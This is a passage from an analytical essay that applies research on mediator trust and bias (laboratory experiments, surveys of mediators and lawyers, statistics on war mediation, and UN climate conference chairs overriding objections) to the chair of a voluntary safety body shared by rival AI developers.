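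The chair can get round this by proposing the threshold herself. In laboratory studies of the late 1960s that Carnevale and Choi mention, mediators helped negotiators save face by suggesting concessions and taking responsibility for them, especially when time was short and the talks were hostile. A negotiator could then give ground without feeling weak. But if B later discovers that the chair presented A's draft as her own, it will have good evidence of the favouritism it suspected. She would be safer asking all three developers for drafts and saying that she had.

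### Testing a mediator who holds things back

In Hörner, Morelli and Squintani's model, a mediator has a reason to conceal part of what each side tells her. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested a simplified version of the model on 144 people, most of them undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. Participants earned $28 on average for about 90 minutes.

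Pairs of subjects tried to divide 100 points, and each subject privately knew whether they were strong or weak. If they failed to agree, only 70 points remained. Two equally matched subjects then got 35 each, but a strong subject facing a weak one took all 70. Random re-pairing every round kept subjects from building reputations with each other.

In one part of the experiment, the two players told each other whether they were strong or weak, truthfully or not, and then made demands. In another, they reported in confidence to a computer, which followed the best rules derived from the theory. These rules stayed on a screen that everyone could see, and had the same form as the mediator's rules in the model but different odds. In the sessions where half of the players were strong, the computer proposed a 70-30 split five times in eight when only one player reported strength, and quit half of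 the time when both did. In all other cases, it proposed 50 each.

With complete honesty and no refusals, pairs would reach agreement 87.5% of the time. In other sessions, where only a third of the players were strong, the predicted rate was 78%. The rate is lower because a weak player is more likely to meet another weak player and gains more by bluffing, so the computer has to quit more often to discourage it. A further part of the experiment used other subjects as mediators.

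| | Direct talks | Computer mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Half of players strong* | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 31% | 57% | 38% |
| Pairs that agreed | 57% | 55% | 50% |
| *A third of players strong* | | | |
| Weak players who admitted it | 30% | 64% | 49% |
| Pairs that agreed | 49% | 46% | 40% |

As the theory predicted, weak players were about twice as willing to admit their weakness confidentially to the computer as to their opponent. But confidentiality led to no more agreement than direct talks did.

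Strong players who refused an equal split caused much of the trouble. If everyone is honest, a strong player who receives that proposal would get 50 on average from fighting, the same as from accepting, so the player has no reason to prefer either.

If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, the chance that the opponent is weak rises slightly, and a fight is worth about 50.3, so a strong player does better by refusing an equal split. If strong players expect each other to refuse, they have even more reason to do so, because accepting then matters only against a weak opponent, whom they would rather fight. When every strong player refuses an equal split, the agreement rate falls from 87.5% to about 56%, even if all the reports are honest. In the experiment, strong players who had reported honestly refused more than a third of these proposals.

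Casella and colleagues prove that whenever the best rules depend on concealment, any expected lying, however rare, makes it rational for honest strong players to refuse the equal split. This can happen without anyone behaving foolishly, because a player who makes the wrong choice may lose only a fraction of a point, while the pair loses an agreement worth 30 points.

A mediator could give up concealment and use rules that still work when some players lie. With half of the players strong, she would always propose 70 and 30 when only one player reported strength, and would quit four times in five when both did. The predicted agreement rate would fall by 7.5 percentage points to 80%, but a few lies would no longer make honest strong players refuse. However, agreement was still far below the prediction in the sessions with fewer strong players, where the rules involved no concealment. Strong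 players there often lied about their strength and then refused the proposal that followed. They lost nothing by doing so, since they would have received at most 70 either way. Casella and colleagues suggest that these players may have wanted to decide for themselves when to fight rather than leave it to the computer.

The human mediators did worse than the computer, but the comparison is not quite fair because they had no training or published rules and each took the role for only ten rounds. They earned 60 points for an accepted proposal, 40 for quitting and 20 for a rejected proposal, so they had some reason to quit when they expected to fail, but nobody could hold them to a promise to do so. Casella and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Blume and colleagues that had a somewhat better result. Only one side held private information in that game, and a mediator who garbled that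 side's messages made people more truthful and raised payoffs moderately.

Executives have more time than these students, and advisers who can do the arithmetic. That might not help, because by that arithmetic a strong player does best to refuse as soon as it expects any lying, and developers surely expect some from each other. A chair who plans to use confidential reports should leave each member clearly better off for accepting her proposal, even if her rules then produce fewer agreements in theory.

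### Mediators with a stake and the power to punish

*Mediation and Conflict Management* (Eisenkopf, 2009) tested mediators with different interests on 323 students at the University of Konstanz. Players A and B shared a pool of 20 balls over three rounds. A ball was worth 1 point to a player who took it in the first round, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. Any ball left at the end was worth 4 points, split equally between the players.

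If neither player touched the pool, they earned 40 points each. But if A left it alone and B emptied it in the last round, B got 60 and A got nothing. Selfish players who reasoned ahead would both try to empty the pool immediately and earn 10 points each. The developers face a similar temptation in a pause. They benefit most as a group if everyone keeps to it until the end, but a company gains by breaking it late.

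Mediators who could communicate first sent the same message to both players. In later rounds they chatted with each player privately, and the players could not talk to each other. Some mediators could also take points away from a player after each round. An impartial mediator earned the average of A's and B's earnings, while a biased one earned two-thirds of A's total and one-third of B's. A mediator with no stake received a fixed 40 points. Eisenkopf counted a conflict whenever a player took even one ball.

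Among groups whose mediator could both talk and punish, conflict broke out in 2 of 14 with an impartial mediator, 5 of 14 with a biased one and 7 of 15 with one who had no stake. The combined earnings of A and B after punishment did not differ significantly between the three types of mediator, and B did no worse than A under a mediator who favoured A. Eisenkopf concludes from this that a biased mediator is as successful as an impartial one. In the later journal article, *Mediation and Conflict Prevention*, Eisenkopf and Bächtiger (2013) also report that bias made little difference when mediators could credibly threaten punishment.

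The numbers are too small to support such a firm conclusion. Conflict was two and a half times as common with biased mediators (5 in 14) as with impartial ones (2 in 14). By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about 38% of the time if bias had no effect. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a large effect of bias.

A more serious limit for an AI body is that every biased mediator in Eisenkopf's experiment could punish, whereas a chair who asks for a voluntary pause is closer to a mediator who can only talk. When impartial mediators could only talk, about six groups in ten had a conflict, roughly the same as when A and B talked to each other without a mediator. A chair who can publish findings has some power to punish, since a company may lose customers as a result, but she would be punishing members who pay her and can leave.

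Threats mattered more than actual punishment. In every group where a mediator who could punish threatened to do so in her opening message, the players did not empty the pool. Impartial mediators made such a threat in 11 of 14 groups, biased ones in 7 of 14 and those with no stake in only 4 of 15. Mediators with no stake may have made fewer threats because they gained nothing from cooperation. When punishment was possible without any communication, there was conflict in all 17 groups.

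The most worrying result for a chair who vouches for other members is that communication without punishment made conflicts less common but more damaging to the losers. The player who did worse in a conflict got about 8 points on average, compared with 14 or 15 when nobody could communicate or punish. Players who felt reassured had left the pool alone, and in the last round some of their opponents took everything. Likewise, if the chair persuades A to hold back and B races, A may end up worse off than if the chair had never spoken to it.

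One biased mediator persuaded her two players to follow a plan that made them give up about 9 points each. With 19 balls left, she told them to wait a round and then take nine each. They pointed out that they would earn more by leaving the pool alone, but she assured each that the other would follow her plan, and both complied. People may follow a mediator's advice because they expect others to, even after they have seen that it is poor.

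### Accepting a decision after losing

The experiments so far mostly concern proposals that a party can refuse, but B cannot refuse the chair's published finding against it. People tend to accept a bad outcome more readily when it came from a fair procedure, which psychologists call the *fair process effect*. If the effect holds for companies, how the chair reached her finding may determine whether B keeps reporting incidents to her.

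A hearing gives B a chance to change the result, for instance by showing that the chair has misread a log file. It also shows B that the chair regards it as a member whose account counts, which can have some value even when the result stays the same. A hearing before publication can do both. One held afterwards can correct the record and influence later cases, but B will have lost customers in the meantime.

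The usual objection is that a hearing without influence looks like a sham. If B discovers that the chair booked the press conference before asking for its comments, B will probably be angrier than if she had never asked. A chair who has made up her mind would do better to say so and explain why. She could still ask B to check the facts, as long as she does not call it a consultation.

A chair needs a long time to prove that her hearings are genuine. Suppose a chair who listens changes one finding in five after hearing from the member concerned. She would leave three findings in a row unchanged about half of the time, so the members can learn very little from three unchanged findings. Twenty in a row would happen only about 1% of the time, but a body with three members may not publish twenty findings in a decade. The chair can give better evidence by writing down, for each point the member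 raised, whether she accepted it and why. The member can then see whether she understood its argument, even if she rejected every point.

Arad and Carnevale's results are a reason not to expect too much from the chair's procedure. Their pro-Israeli subjects judged the third party by how well the proposal suited them, and B, which has just lost, may judge the chair the same way. Her procedure may do more to persuade A and C, which have not lost this time and want to know how she would treat them. It may also persuade regulators and customers, which would make it harder for B to dismiss the finding in public.

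No experiment described above varied whether the losing side had a hearing or how the third party answered an accusation of fault. The case for hearings and the advice below on answering accusations therefore rest on argument and would need separate tests.

### Answering a charge of error or favouritism

After the finding, B may question the chair's competence by saying she got the facts wrong, or her integrity by saying she went easy on A in a similar case. She can apologise, deny the charge or explain what she did, but the best answer to one charge may be a poor answer to the other.

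An apology shows B that the chair regrets what happened, but it also confirms that it happened. The harm to her depends on how often a good chair would do the same thing. An admitted error is weak evidence of incompetence because careful people also make mistakes, but admitted favouritism is strong evidence of partiality because fair people seldom do secret favours. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. B starts out 80% confident in the chair, hears her admit a fault, and then sees her issue ten findings without another fault.

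| | Error | Favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| How often a good chair does it | 5% of findings | 0.5% of findings |
| How often a bad chair does it | 25% of findings | 10% of findings |
| B's confidence before | 80% | 80% |
| After she admits it | 44% | 17% |
| After ten findings without another fault | 89% | 35% |

After ten findings without another mistake, confidence in the chair's competence is higher than it was at the start, because a careless chair would probably have made another by then. Trust in her fairness recovers slowly, because even a biased chair treats the members alike most of the time, so ten fair findings are only weak evidence that she is impartial.

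When the chair is rightly accused of an error, she should therefore admit it quickly, correct the finding as publicly as she published it, and explain what misled her. The explanation lets B judge whether the same thing could happen again. If she denies an error that B can prove from its own records, B will doubt her honesty as well as her competence.

Even a guilty chair has a strong reason to deny favouritism, because admitting it would do her so much harm. B knows this, so it learns almost nothing from a bare denial. An innocent chair needs to show B something that a guilty one could not. She might publish the test she applied to both companies, or the dates of her decisions, if they show that she settled on the test before she knew which company it would hurt. If she did favour A, she would have to admit it and give up decisions that involve A, and she may not be able to stay in the post.

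B is likely to make both charges together, saying that the finding was wrong because the chair is close to A. If she apologizes for the error, she may seem to be admitting the bias too. She should say exactly what she got wrong and answer the charge of bias separately, with evidence. The problem is worse because a member that thinks she is on its side will excuse a mistake more easily than one that already suspects her. A might see the whole matter as a clerical slip and wonder why B is still complaining.

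The best evidence that the chair treated companies A and B alike may also be something A told her in confidence. Under the American mediators' code, she could not show it to B without A's consent, and A has little reason to give it. Before any dispute arises, the members could name an outsider who may read the chair's files and tell them whether she applied the same test to each company. B would still have to take the word of the outsider, who did not make the decision and so has less reason to defend it.

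## Surveys of mediations and statistics of international disputes

Parties to real mediations have jobs, money or territory at stake, while subjects in an experiment collect a few dollars and never meet the mediator again. Researchers have studied real mediations in two ways. Some asked mediators, lawyers and parties why they trusted a particular mediator. Others compared how biased and neutral mediators fared in wars. Nearly all of this evidence concerns mediators, so it applies better to a chair's work as a broker than to her rulings.

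### What mediators and lawyers say

Stephen Goldberg, a mediator and law professor, asked 30 experienced mediators how they got people to settle. Nearly all had handled more than 100 disputes, mostly over business, labour or employment. Three-quarters of the 30 credited rapport, which they described as a relationship of understanding, empathy and trust. Most thought they built it by listening in a way that showed they cared, and fewer mentioned their own honesty.

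Mediators are poorly placed to know why clients trusted them, so Goldberg and his colleague Margaret Shaw then asked people who had represented the parties. *Further Investigation into the Secrets of Successful and Unsuccessful Mediators* (2008) reports that the mediators supplied 329 names and that 216 of those people replied, seven in ten of them lawyers. Goldberg and Shaw later asked the same 216 about mediators who had made a settlement less likely, or whom they would never use again. The figures on failure come from 96 of those respondents.

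| Quality | Named as a reason for success | Its absence named as a reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness, empathy, respect | 60% | 20% |
| Integrity (honesty, neutrality, keeping confidences) | 53% | 48% |
| Intelligence, preparation, knowledge of the law | 47% | 16% |
| Patience and persistence | 35% | 11% |
| Useful evaluation of each side's case | 33% | 7% |
| Proposing solutions | 18% | 3% |
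| Candour and firmness | 17% | 24% |

People praised mediators for most of these qualities far more often than they criticized them for lacking them, but integrity came up almost as often in complaints as in praise. This suggests that clients forgive a cold or badly prepared mediator more readily than a dishonest one. The comparison is rough, because someone asked to describe a mediator they would never hire again will naturally recall the worst thing that mediator did.

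The integrity category is also broad. It covers leaking confidences, misreporting the other side's position, taking sides, making up one's mind too soon and wanting a settlement at all costs, so the 48% is not a measure of how often partiality alone was the problem. Still, the complaint about wanting a settlement at all costs matches a conclusion of the formal models, in which nobody believes a mediator who wants any deal she can get. Respondents also described how mediators get caught. One later learned from the opposing lawyer that the mediator had been dishonest about the other side's position. Another complained of mediators who told each side that its case was terrible, a tactic that fails as soon as the two sides talk to each other.

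A chair who has just angered one member may be tempted to do no more than pass messages, which risks making the mediation fail. About a quarter of the people who described a failure complained that the mediator only went through the motions (bottom row of the table). One respondent wished the mediator had pushed his own side too, "when we more than deserved to be pushed". Fey and Ramsay's theorem gives a reason to expect this, since a go-between who only relays what each side says often adds nothing to direct talks.

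Lawyers and mediators disagreed most about the value of a mediator's frank opinion of the case. A third of the lawyers valued it, but fewer than a tenth of the mediators thought it important. In a commercial dispute, such an opinion is usually a forecast of what a court or an arbitrator would decide, and the client's own lawyers can check it. The chair of a safety body may have no outside ruling to forecast. If she tells a developer that its safeguards look weak, the developer will take this as a preview of her own finding and may stop discussing its weaknesses with her.

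Goldberg and Shaw conclude that trust is a core element, perhaps the core element, of a mediator's success. Part of their evidence is that 11 of the 13 mediators with the highest overall scores stood out on friendliness, integrity or knowledge. But they calculated the overall scores partly from those same three qualities, so many of the top mediators were bound to stand out on at least one of them. If scores on the three qualities were unrelated and followed a bell curve, about four in ten of all the mediators would stand out on at least one by chance.

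The mediators also chose who would judge them, and one who had leaked a confidence is unlikely to have listed that case. The New York City Bar Association's *Mediation Through the Eyes of NY Litigators* (2023) found that lawyers' views of mediation depended most on the mediator's ability. When asked what they liked about mediation, 40% named a skilled, effective mediator, and 47% named a poor one when asked what they disliked. These answers don't show whether the lawyers wanted a mediator who was honest, clever or kind. About 7% disliked mediators' habit of giving everyone something regardless of the merits, and 4% complained that the mediator was too aggressive.

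An American Bar Association task force ran ten sets of focus groups and collected more than 100 written responses from mediators and people who use them. According to Indisputably's *Call Mediation Profs*, a post for law teachers, the task force identified four main issues in the quality of mediation: preparation, fitting the process to the case, help with analysis, and persistence. Impartiality is not on the list, probably because both sides in such cases choose the mediator together and pass over anyone they suspect of bias, so other qualities distinguish the mediators who are left. The members of an AI body can screen candidates in the same way before they appoint a chair, but they can't repeat this each time a dispute turns one of them against her.

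### What the parties say

Lawyers may hire mediators many times, whereas their clients often meet only one. Jean Poitras, a Canadian professor of conflict management, asked the clients in *What Makes Parties Trust Mediators?* (2009). Pressman, in *The Importance of Trust in the Mediator*, summarises the study. It used questionnaires from employers and employees after 105 mediations by 36 full-time mediators. Poitras found five sources of trust:

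- mastery of the process
- explaining the process
- warmth and consideration
- chemistry with the parties
- lack of bias

Pressman lists lack of bias last but does not say that the list is ranked. In a second article, *How the Mediator Gains the Parties’ Trust*, he reports that more than 35% of respondents mentioned mastery, which included professionalism, self-assurance and familiarity with the case.

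Pressman uses these results to argue that lawyers worry too much about which side a mediator used to represent. He recalls a lawyer who acted for plaintiffs for 30 years and then, as a mediator, won the trust of both sides. If he is right, a chair who once worked for one of the developers could also win the trust of its rivals. But Pressman is a mediator who used to act for franchisors, so he has an interest in the conclusion, and Poitras's study does not establish it. Poitras recorded how the mediator came across to clients who may have known little about her past, whereas executives at B would know exactly where the chair used to work.

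Poitras later measured impartiality directly in *The strategic use of caucus to facilitate parties’ trust in mediators* (2013), using 251 questionnaires from workplace mediations run by Quebec's labour standards commission. The parties rated the mediator's impartiality and empathy, and their own trust in the mediator, from 1 to 6. Impartiality meant giving both sides an equal chance to speak without favouring either. At first, it mattered about twice as much to trust as empathy did, with average regression weights of 0.67 and 0.32.

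The order reversed after Poitras trained the mediators to show empathy in a short private meeting with each party early on. In the next group of cases, the weights were 0.20 for impartiality and 0.73 for empathy. One of his explanations is that parties who do not see the mediator being kind to their opponent stop watching her for bias. Impartiality's rank may therefore depend on how much of the mediator's conduct each side can see. Everyone can see a published finding, so B is likely to judge the chair mainly on whether she was even-handed.

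Poitras also found only a weak correlation (0.13) between trust and settlement, so differences in trust could account for less than 2% of the variation in outcomes. Consistent with this, about 44% of respondents in the earlier study reported below-average trust, yet about 82% of the cases settled. If the respondents settled at the same rate as the cases, at least 26 of every 44 people with below-average trust reached agreement.

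One possible reason, which Poitras takes from another study he worked on, is that once trust reaches a minimum level, more of it brings no more settlements. If that holds for a safety body, the chair does not need B to like her after the finding, as long as B's trust stays above the minimum. But the average trust rating in Quebec was 5.3 out of 6, so the data include too few people who had lost faith in their mediator to show where the minimum lies or how a mediator gets back above it.

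### What people cannot report about their own trust

A client who likes the mediator tends to rate her highly on everything. In Poitras's data, ratings of impartiality and empathy were strongly correlated (0.73), and he warns that the statistical links may be inflated because each set of ratings came from one person. Some people may have trusted the mediator because she was impartial, while others may have called her impartial because they already trusted her.

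Respondents also can't report lies they never discovered, so the surveys measure how honest a mediator seems. A mediator who deceives both sides skilfully will get high marks for honesty until someone finds out. A respondent who says that the mediator's patience produced the settlement is also guessing what a less patient one would have achieved.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying what people do. The Jury Expert's *Civil Case Mediations Observations and Conclusions* (2009) describes an investigation of 62 civil mediations that sought to record how mediators, plaintiffs and defendants behaved, which earlier studies had not reported. Others have compared mediators' views with those of the parties. In a small study that the Resolution Systems Institute describes, large majorities of both groups said that impartiality built trust, along with listening, fairness and a grasp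 of the dispute. The parties also trusted mediators who concentrated on a resolution and offered them options. The agreement between the two groups makes it less likely that mediators are simply flattering themselves, though both may be repeating common ideas about what a good mediator should be.

Equal treatment may also seem unequal to the parties. Poitras cites 1985 research by Vallone and colleagues, which suggests that both parties may think a mediator favours the other side even when she gives them the same sympathetic attention. Complaints from A and B at the same time are therefore weak evidence that the chair is biased. They are also weak evidence that she is being fair, because a chair who treated both of them badly would hear the same complaints.

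### Biased and neutral mediators in wars

Governments that mediate wars are often friendly with one side, so researchers can compare them with neutral mediators. In *Who Brings Which Peace*, Svensson (2009) examined the content of peace agreements in civil wars. He argues that neutral mediators, who mainly want the war to end, rush the parties into lower-quality agreements. Biased mediators make sure the agreement includes guarantees for the side they want to protect. According to E-International Relations, Svensson concluded that neutral mediators do not produce the institutional arrangements, such as political power-sharing, that presumably matter for peace and democracy.

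In *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, Beber (2012) argues nearly the opposite, that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. Both views could be right, because a mediator can do well by one measure and badly by another. Invented figures for 100 attempts by each type of mediator illustrate this.

| | Neutral mediators | Biased mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
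| Agreements | 50 | 35 |
| Agreements with guarantees for the weaker side | 10 | 14 |
| Agreements still in force after five years | 25 | 21 |

Neutral mediators reached more agreements and ended more wars for at least five years (25 against 21). Agreements reached through biased mediators were more likely to contain guarantees (40% against 20%) and more likely to last (60% against 50%). Two researchers could therefore report these results accurately but recommend different kinds of mediator, depending on which measure they used.

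Success rates also depend on whether researchers count attempts or disputes. The Issue Correlates of War dataset, which covers disputes between states from 1816 to 2001, lists 532 attempts at mediation in 132 disputes, or about four per dispute. It classifies 41% of the attempts as effective, meaning that the parties complied with a mediated agreement or settled the whole issue. A mediator who fails three times and then succeeds in the same dispute has a success rate of 25% per attempt and 100% per dispute. The rate per dispute is more relevant to a chair who meets the same members regularly.

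According to E-International Relations, scholars who favour biased mediators judge success too narrowly, almost entirely by whether there is a peace deal, and short time frames make mediators who use pressure look better because pressure works faster than helping the parties to talk. This objection conflates bias with pressure, although a neutral mediator can press both sides hard and a biased one can be gentle. It is therefore a stronger argument against judging a mediator soon after the signing than against biased mediators. Svensson has since written a book that, according to its publisher, Routledge, proposes a new way of measuring success and sets out four mechanisms by which biased mediators can be effective. Its cases include India and Norway in Sri Lanka, China in Cambodia and Russia in Georgia.

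A safety body could make the mistake that Svensson attributes to neutral mediators. A chair who wants an announcement before a summit might get A, B and C to sign a one-page promise to pause that neither defines a pause nor provides a way to check it, and this would still count as a success in a tally of agreements. A chair who worried on behalf of one developer would want to know how that company could tell whether the others had stopped, and might produce a better text. Her fear of a bad agreement would make her useful, and a chair can have the same fear on behalf of all three companies. The members can encourage this by deciding beforehand what any pause agreement must contain.

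### Who mediates which wars

Biased and neutral mediators also mediate different wars, which can distort comparisons between them. In this second invented example, biased mediators are better than neutral ones at settling both easy and hard wars, but most of the wars they mediate are hard.

| | Neutral mediators | Biased mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Easier wars | 48 of 80 settled (60%) | 14 of 20 settled (70%) |
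| Harder wars | 4 of 20 settled (20%) | 24 of 80 settled (30%) |
| All wars | 52 of 100 settled | 38 of 100 settled |

The bottom row makes neutral mediators look much better, although a biased one would be the better choice for any one of these wars. This is a selection effect, and it can also make mediation as a whole look harmful. International disputes with a mediator are less likely to end in a peace treaty than those the parties negotiate alone, and mediated agreements are more likely to fail. This is probably because mediation is burdensome, so the parties turn to it only when they cannot settle by themselves.

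Researchers can correct for differences they can measure, such as how costly a war has been. In a report on a wider research project, Svensson says that the parties to civil conflicts accept mediation only in the most costly ones, which is not true of conflicts between states. A third party's relationship with the combatants also has more influence on offers of mediation in civil conflicts. Data on civil wars therefore come from an unusual set of cases in which ties matter more than elsewhere. Other differences are not recorded in datasets. For example, if a government offers to mediate because it has heard privately that one side is ready to give up, it will look more skilful than it was.

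Beber argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to offer their services. Motive may explain part of this, since a government with no friend in a war has much less reason to spend money and risk prestige on ending it than an ally of one side does. If Beber is right, the record of past mediations omits many of the best potential mediators and understates what they could achieve. A safety body can avoid this problem by paying someone without a stake to mediate, provided that the pay does not depend on the result.

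The parties also select mediators. In the model in *Biased Mediation*, they reject a mediator who is too biased. If real combatants do the same, most of the mediators whom researchers code as biased will be ones whose bias the other side found tolerable. A finding that such mediators do well would then be weak evidence about a chair whom one member already regards as its rival's agent.

### Ties to both sides

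*Leanings and Dealings* examines every case from 1975 to 2004 in which an international organisation mediated a civil war. The organisations were rarely neutral towards the combatants. Those whose member states supported both sides did better than those whose members stayed disinterested, and those with significant trade leverage were also more likely to succeed.

This resembles Kydd's mediator who is biased towards both sides and can reassure each of them. It is also relevant to a body whose members are the rivals, because that body has ties to everyone in the dispute. But the members of these international organisations were governments outside the conflict, and each combatant could expect one of them to protect its interests. When the chair of a safety body investigates developer B, the other members are B's competitors. B benefits from balanced ties only if the chair or someone on her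 staff understands B's position well enough to explain it fairly to A and C.

Other researchers also doubt that impartiality alone decides the outcome. Lee's (2013) dissertation on states as mediators, *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest*, finds that the chance of success depends on the sum of impartiality and interest, not on the level of either one. A perfectly impartial government that cares little about the dispute may therefore do no better than a less impartial one that cares a great deal. This fits the lawyers' complaints about mediators who made no real effort. The sum probably does not hold at the extremes, since no amount of interest would make B accept a chair who always ruled for A.

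In *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation*, Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels argue that combatants have reasons to mislead a mediator. Experienced diplomats who know the country, the combatants and civil society are harder to mislead and more effective. Nearly half of Goldberg and Shaw's respondents likewise credited a mediator's intelligence, preparation or knowledge. This is one of the safer findings to apply to AI because two such different groups of mediators show the same pattern. A chair who can't follow a technical argument about safeguards has to rely on someone who can, and that person will often work for a member.

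### What applies to rival developers

The lawyers in Goldberg and Shaw's surveys resemble developers more than the workplace clients do, because they are professionals who may use the same mediator several times. If they stop trusting a mediator, they can hire another for the next case. A developer can't replace a shared chair on its own, so it has to persuade the other members, leave the body or put up with her. B might well stay but quietly cooperate less, by sending junior staff to meetings or reporting only what the rules require. A survey of members might show this late or not at all, since B has little reason to disclose it.

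Keeping confidences becomes more important the longer a relationship lasts. One respondent described a mediation that collapsed when the parties learned that the mediator had passed on a secret. That mediator knew secrets from one dispute, but after three years a chair would know about the delays, incidents and internal arguments of all three developers, and something A told her in the first year could become valuable to B in the third. If she leaks it, all three have reason to wonder what else she has passed on.

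Warmth may not last as well between companies as between people, because executives change jobs. Poitras cites a theory that a mediator's benevolence eventually matters more to trust than her integrity does, which would favour a chair who gets on well with everyone. However, B's next head of safety will have the chair's finding on file but not her predecessor's goodwill towards the chair. Written reasons for each decision would help a newcomer more.

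Most of what makes a biased mediator useful in a war is missing from a shared AI safety body. A government that arms or finances one side can press it to make concessions and keep its word. A chair who used to work for A raises the same suspicion of bias but has no comparable power over A. Combatants may also tolerate a biased mediator who offers a way out, because dismissing the mediator would not end the war. B, however, can leave a voluntary body and go on selling its models, although its customers and regulators may ask why it left.

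The surveys can help members check a candidate's references. Goldberg and Shaw suggest asking about particular qualities rather than how good a job someone did. For a chair, the most telling question to ask references is probably whether what she had told them matched the other side's account of the talks, once they could compare the two.

Selection effects would persist inside the body because members can choose which disputes to bring to the chair, even though she, unlike a government, cannot choose which ones to mediate. Suppose B no longer trusts her after the finding against it and stops reporting borderline incidents. She will then handle fewer difficult cases and a larger share of her decisions will go unopposed, so her record will seem to improve. To detect this, the body would have to track how many incidents each member reports and compare the figures with incidents that become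 public in other ways.

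## Treaty chairs who overrode an objection

Surveys of mediation reveal little about what happens when a chair declares a decision over a member's protest. Presidents of the UN climate conferences have done this several times, in public and in front of most of the world's governments. They can do it because the parties have never agreed how to vote. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010), the parties have applied draft rules of procedure since their first conference, except for the rule on voting, but have never adopted them. They decide by consensus instead. Consensus has no agreed definition, so a president who overrides an objection is also ruling on what it means.

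### Copenhagen 2009

Denmark presided over the 2009 UN climate conference, at which governments hoped to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, which obliges only developed countries to cut emissions. Meilstrup (2010), in *The Runaway Summit*, uses interviews with Danish ministers and officials to explain how the presidency lost control. The climate minister, Connie Hedegaard, wanted to work through the formal UN talks, but the prime minister's office had little faith in them and wrote its own compromise text. The prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, sought reactions to it from other leaders, mostly the leaders of close allies such as the United States, Canada and Australia, but also those of China, India, Brazil and several poorer countries.

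Shortly before the conference, his office invited between twenty and thirty governments to discuss the text. The United States, Russia and China refused to come unless they saw it first, so the office sent it out, despite a government decision against letting copies circulate. On the second day of the conference, *The Guardian* published a leaked version. This was an old draft of only half the proposal, and without the other half it seemed to ignore the Kyoto Protocol. Sudan, which chaired the main group of developing countries, denounced the text as undemocratic, although by Meilstrup's account Sudan had already seen it at the meeting. Showing Sudan the draft in private had not protected the Danes, because Sudan could still attack it on behalf of the countries that had not been there.

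In the second week the Danes announced that they would present a revised text. The other governments, even Britain and Australia, blocked it without having read it. A negotiator interviewed for Walker and Biedenkopf's *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators* (2020) thought the proposal was well balanced and realistic, but said that by then nobody trusted the Danes.

Rasmussen had taken over from Hedegaard as president. He ignored delegates who wanted to raise points of order, and Venezuela's lead negotiator, Claudia Salerno, banged her nameplate on the desk until her hand bled. He also called for a vote, although the conference had no rule for voting, and told the delegates that he did not know "your rules".

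About thirty leaders tried to write an agreement themselves, and the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main points in a separate meeting. Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan and Venezuela opposed the resulting Copenhagen Accord when it reached the full conference. The conference overrode nobody. It "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it, leaving each country to decide whether to sign up. Within a year more than 140 countries, most of the conference's members, had signed up, and more than 80 had submitted targets or other plans. Most accounts treat Copenhagen as a disaster, which is a fair description of the chairing but not of the support the accord later won.

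The objectors' complaint came up again at the opening of the next conference, in Cancún, so the new president took office during an argument about her own powers. Papua New Guinea blamed the failure on procedure and asked for the option of voting "when all else fails". Bolivia replied that the problem had been the organisers' failure to respect the multilateral process, not the consensus rule. India and Saudi Arabia also defended consensus.

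### Cancún 2010

The president was Patricia Espinosa, Mexico's foreign minister. Monheim (2015) describes in *The management of multilateral negotiations* how the Mexicans courted the countries that had felt neglected in Copenhagen, including Bolivia and its Latin American allies. Any delegation could join the small informal meetings. The Mexicans also kept promising that there would be "no Mexican text". In the second week, pairs of ministers, one from a developed and one from a developing country, led the talks on the main issues, and the other delegates heard about their progress in regular open sessions. When Espinosa released a compromise text on the last day, the delegates gave her a standing ovation.

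Bolivia alone opposed the Cancun agreement. Its ambassador, Pablo Solón, objected that the text guaranteed 4°C of warming, according to Climate Action's *Cancun agreement is ecocide says UN ambassador*, and he asked for a chance to discuss it. Bolivia proposed that the meeting simply "take note" of the text, as in Copenhagen, according to notes of the debate in the Green Party of Canada's *Bolivia takes the floor. We cannot violate the rules we have agreed*. Shortly before four in the morning, Espinosa declared the decisions adopted instead.

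She gave her reasons immediately. She said that governments had discussed the issues for years and that the decision was their collective work. The conference would record Bolivia's position, she said, but consensus did not mean unanimity or give one country a veto. The United States supported her, observing that the conference had always worked by something closer to general agreement because it had never adopted its rules.

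Solón answered that consensus requires the absence of any explicit objection, and that she was setting a bad precedent. He had a reasonable case, and Bolivia had already defended the consensus rule on the opening day. Despite the applause, there was some discomfort in the hall. According to Third World Resurgence, Norway said that many there shared Bolivia's concerns but could address them later. The advocacy group Third World Network reported that many developing countries accepted the drafts despite their doubts because the mood was "all or nothing".

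Bolivia afterwards called the agreement "a hollow and false victory", and Solón announced that the country would go to the International Court of Justice, according to La Prensa San Diego. But Bolivia did not persuade the rest of the conference to reopen the decision. Monheim, who admires Espinosa's management, still calls her ruling borderline.

### Doha 2012

Two years later Russia, a much more powerful country than Bolivia, objected in Doha, where governments wanted to extend the Kyoto Protocol for a second period. Russia had a material interest at stake because the draft limited how much of its large surplus of emission allowances it could carry over from the first period.

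Before the final session, the conference president, Abdullah bin Hamad al-Attiyah, said that nobody was entirely satisfied but that he sensed general agreement. He said he did not want to open "the box of Pandora" again because the talks would never end. Rappler's *Troubled UN climate talks run into extra time* quotes these remarks, which he made on Saturday, when the talks were already a day late. Delegates saw Russia's chief negotiator, Oleg Shamanov, deep in conversation with al-Attiyah before the session resumed that evening, so an objection is unlikely to have surprised the president.

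Al-Attiyah then gaveled through one decision after another, "riding roughshod over country objections", as NDTV put it. Russia, speaking also for Ukraine and Belarus, protested after the adoption, Third World Network reported. Its delegate complained about the decision, al-Attiyah's loud voice and his use of the gavel. At a press conference, al-Attiyah called the Russian "his friend" and said he had been extremely patient through 48 hours of almost continuous negotiation, according to IFP Info.

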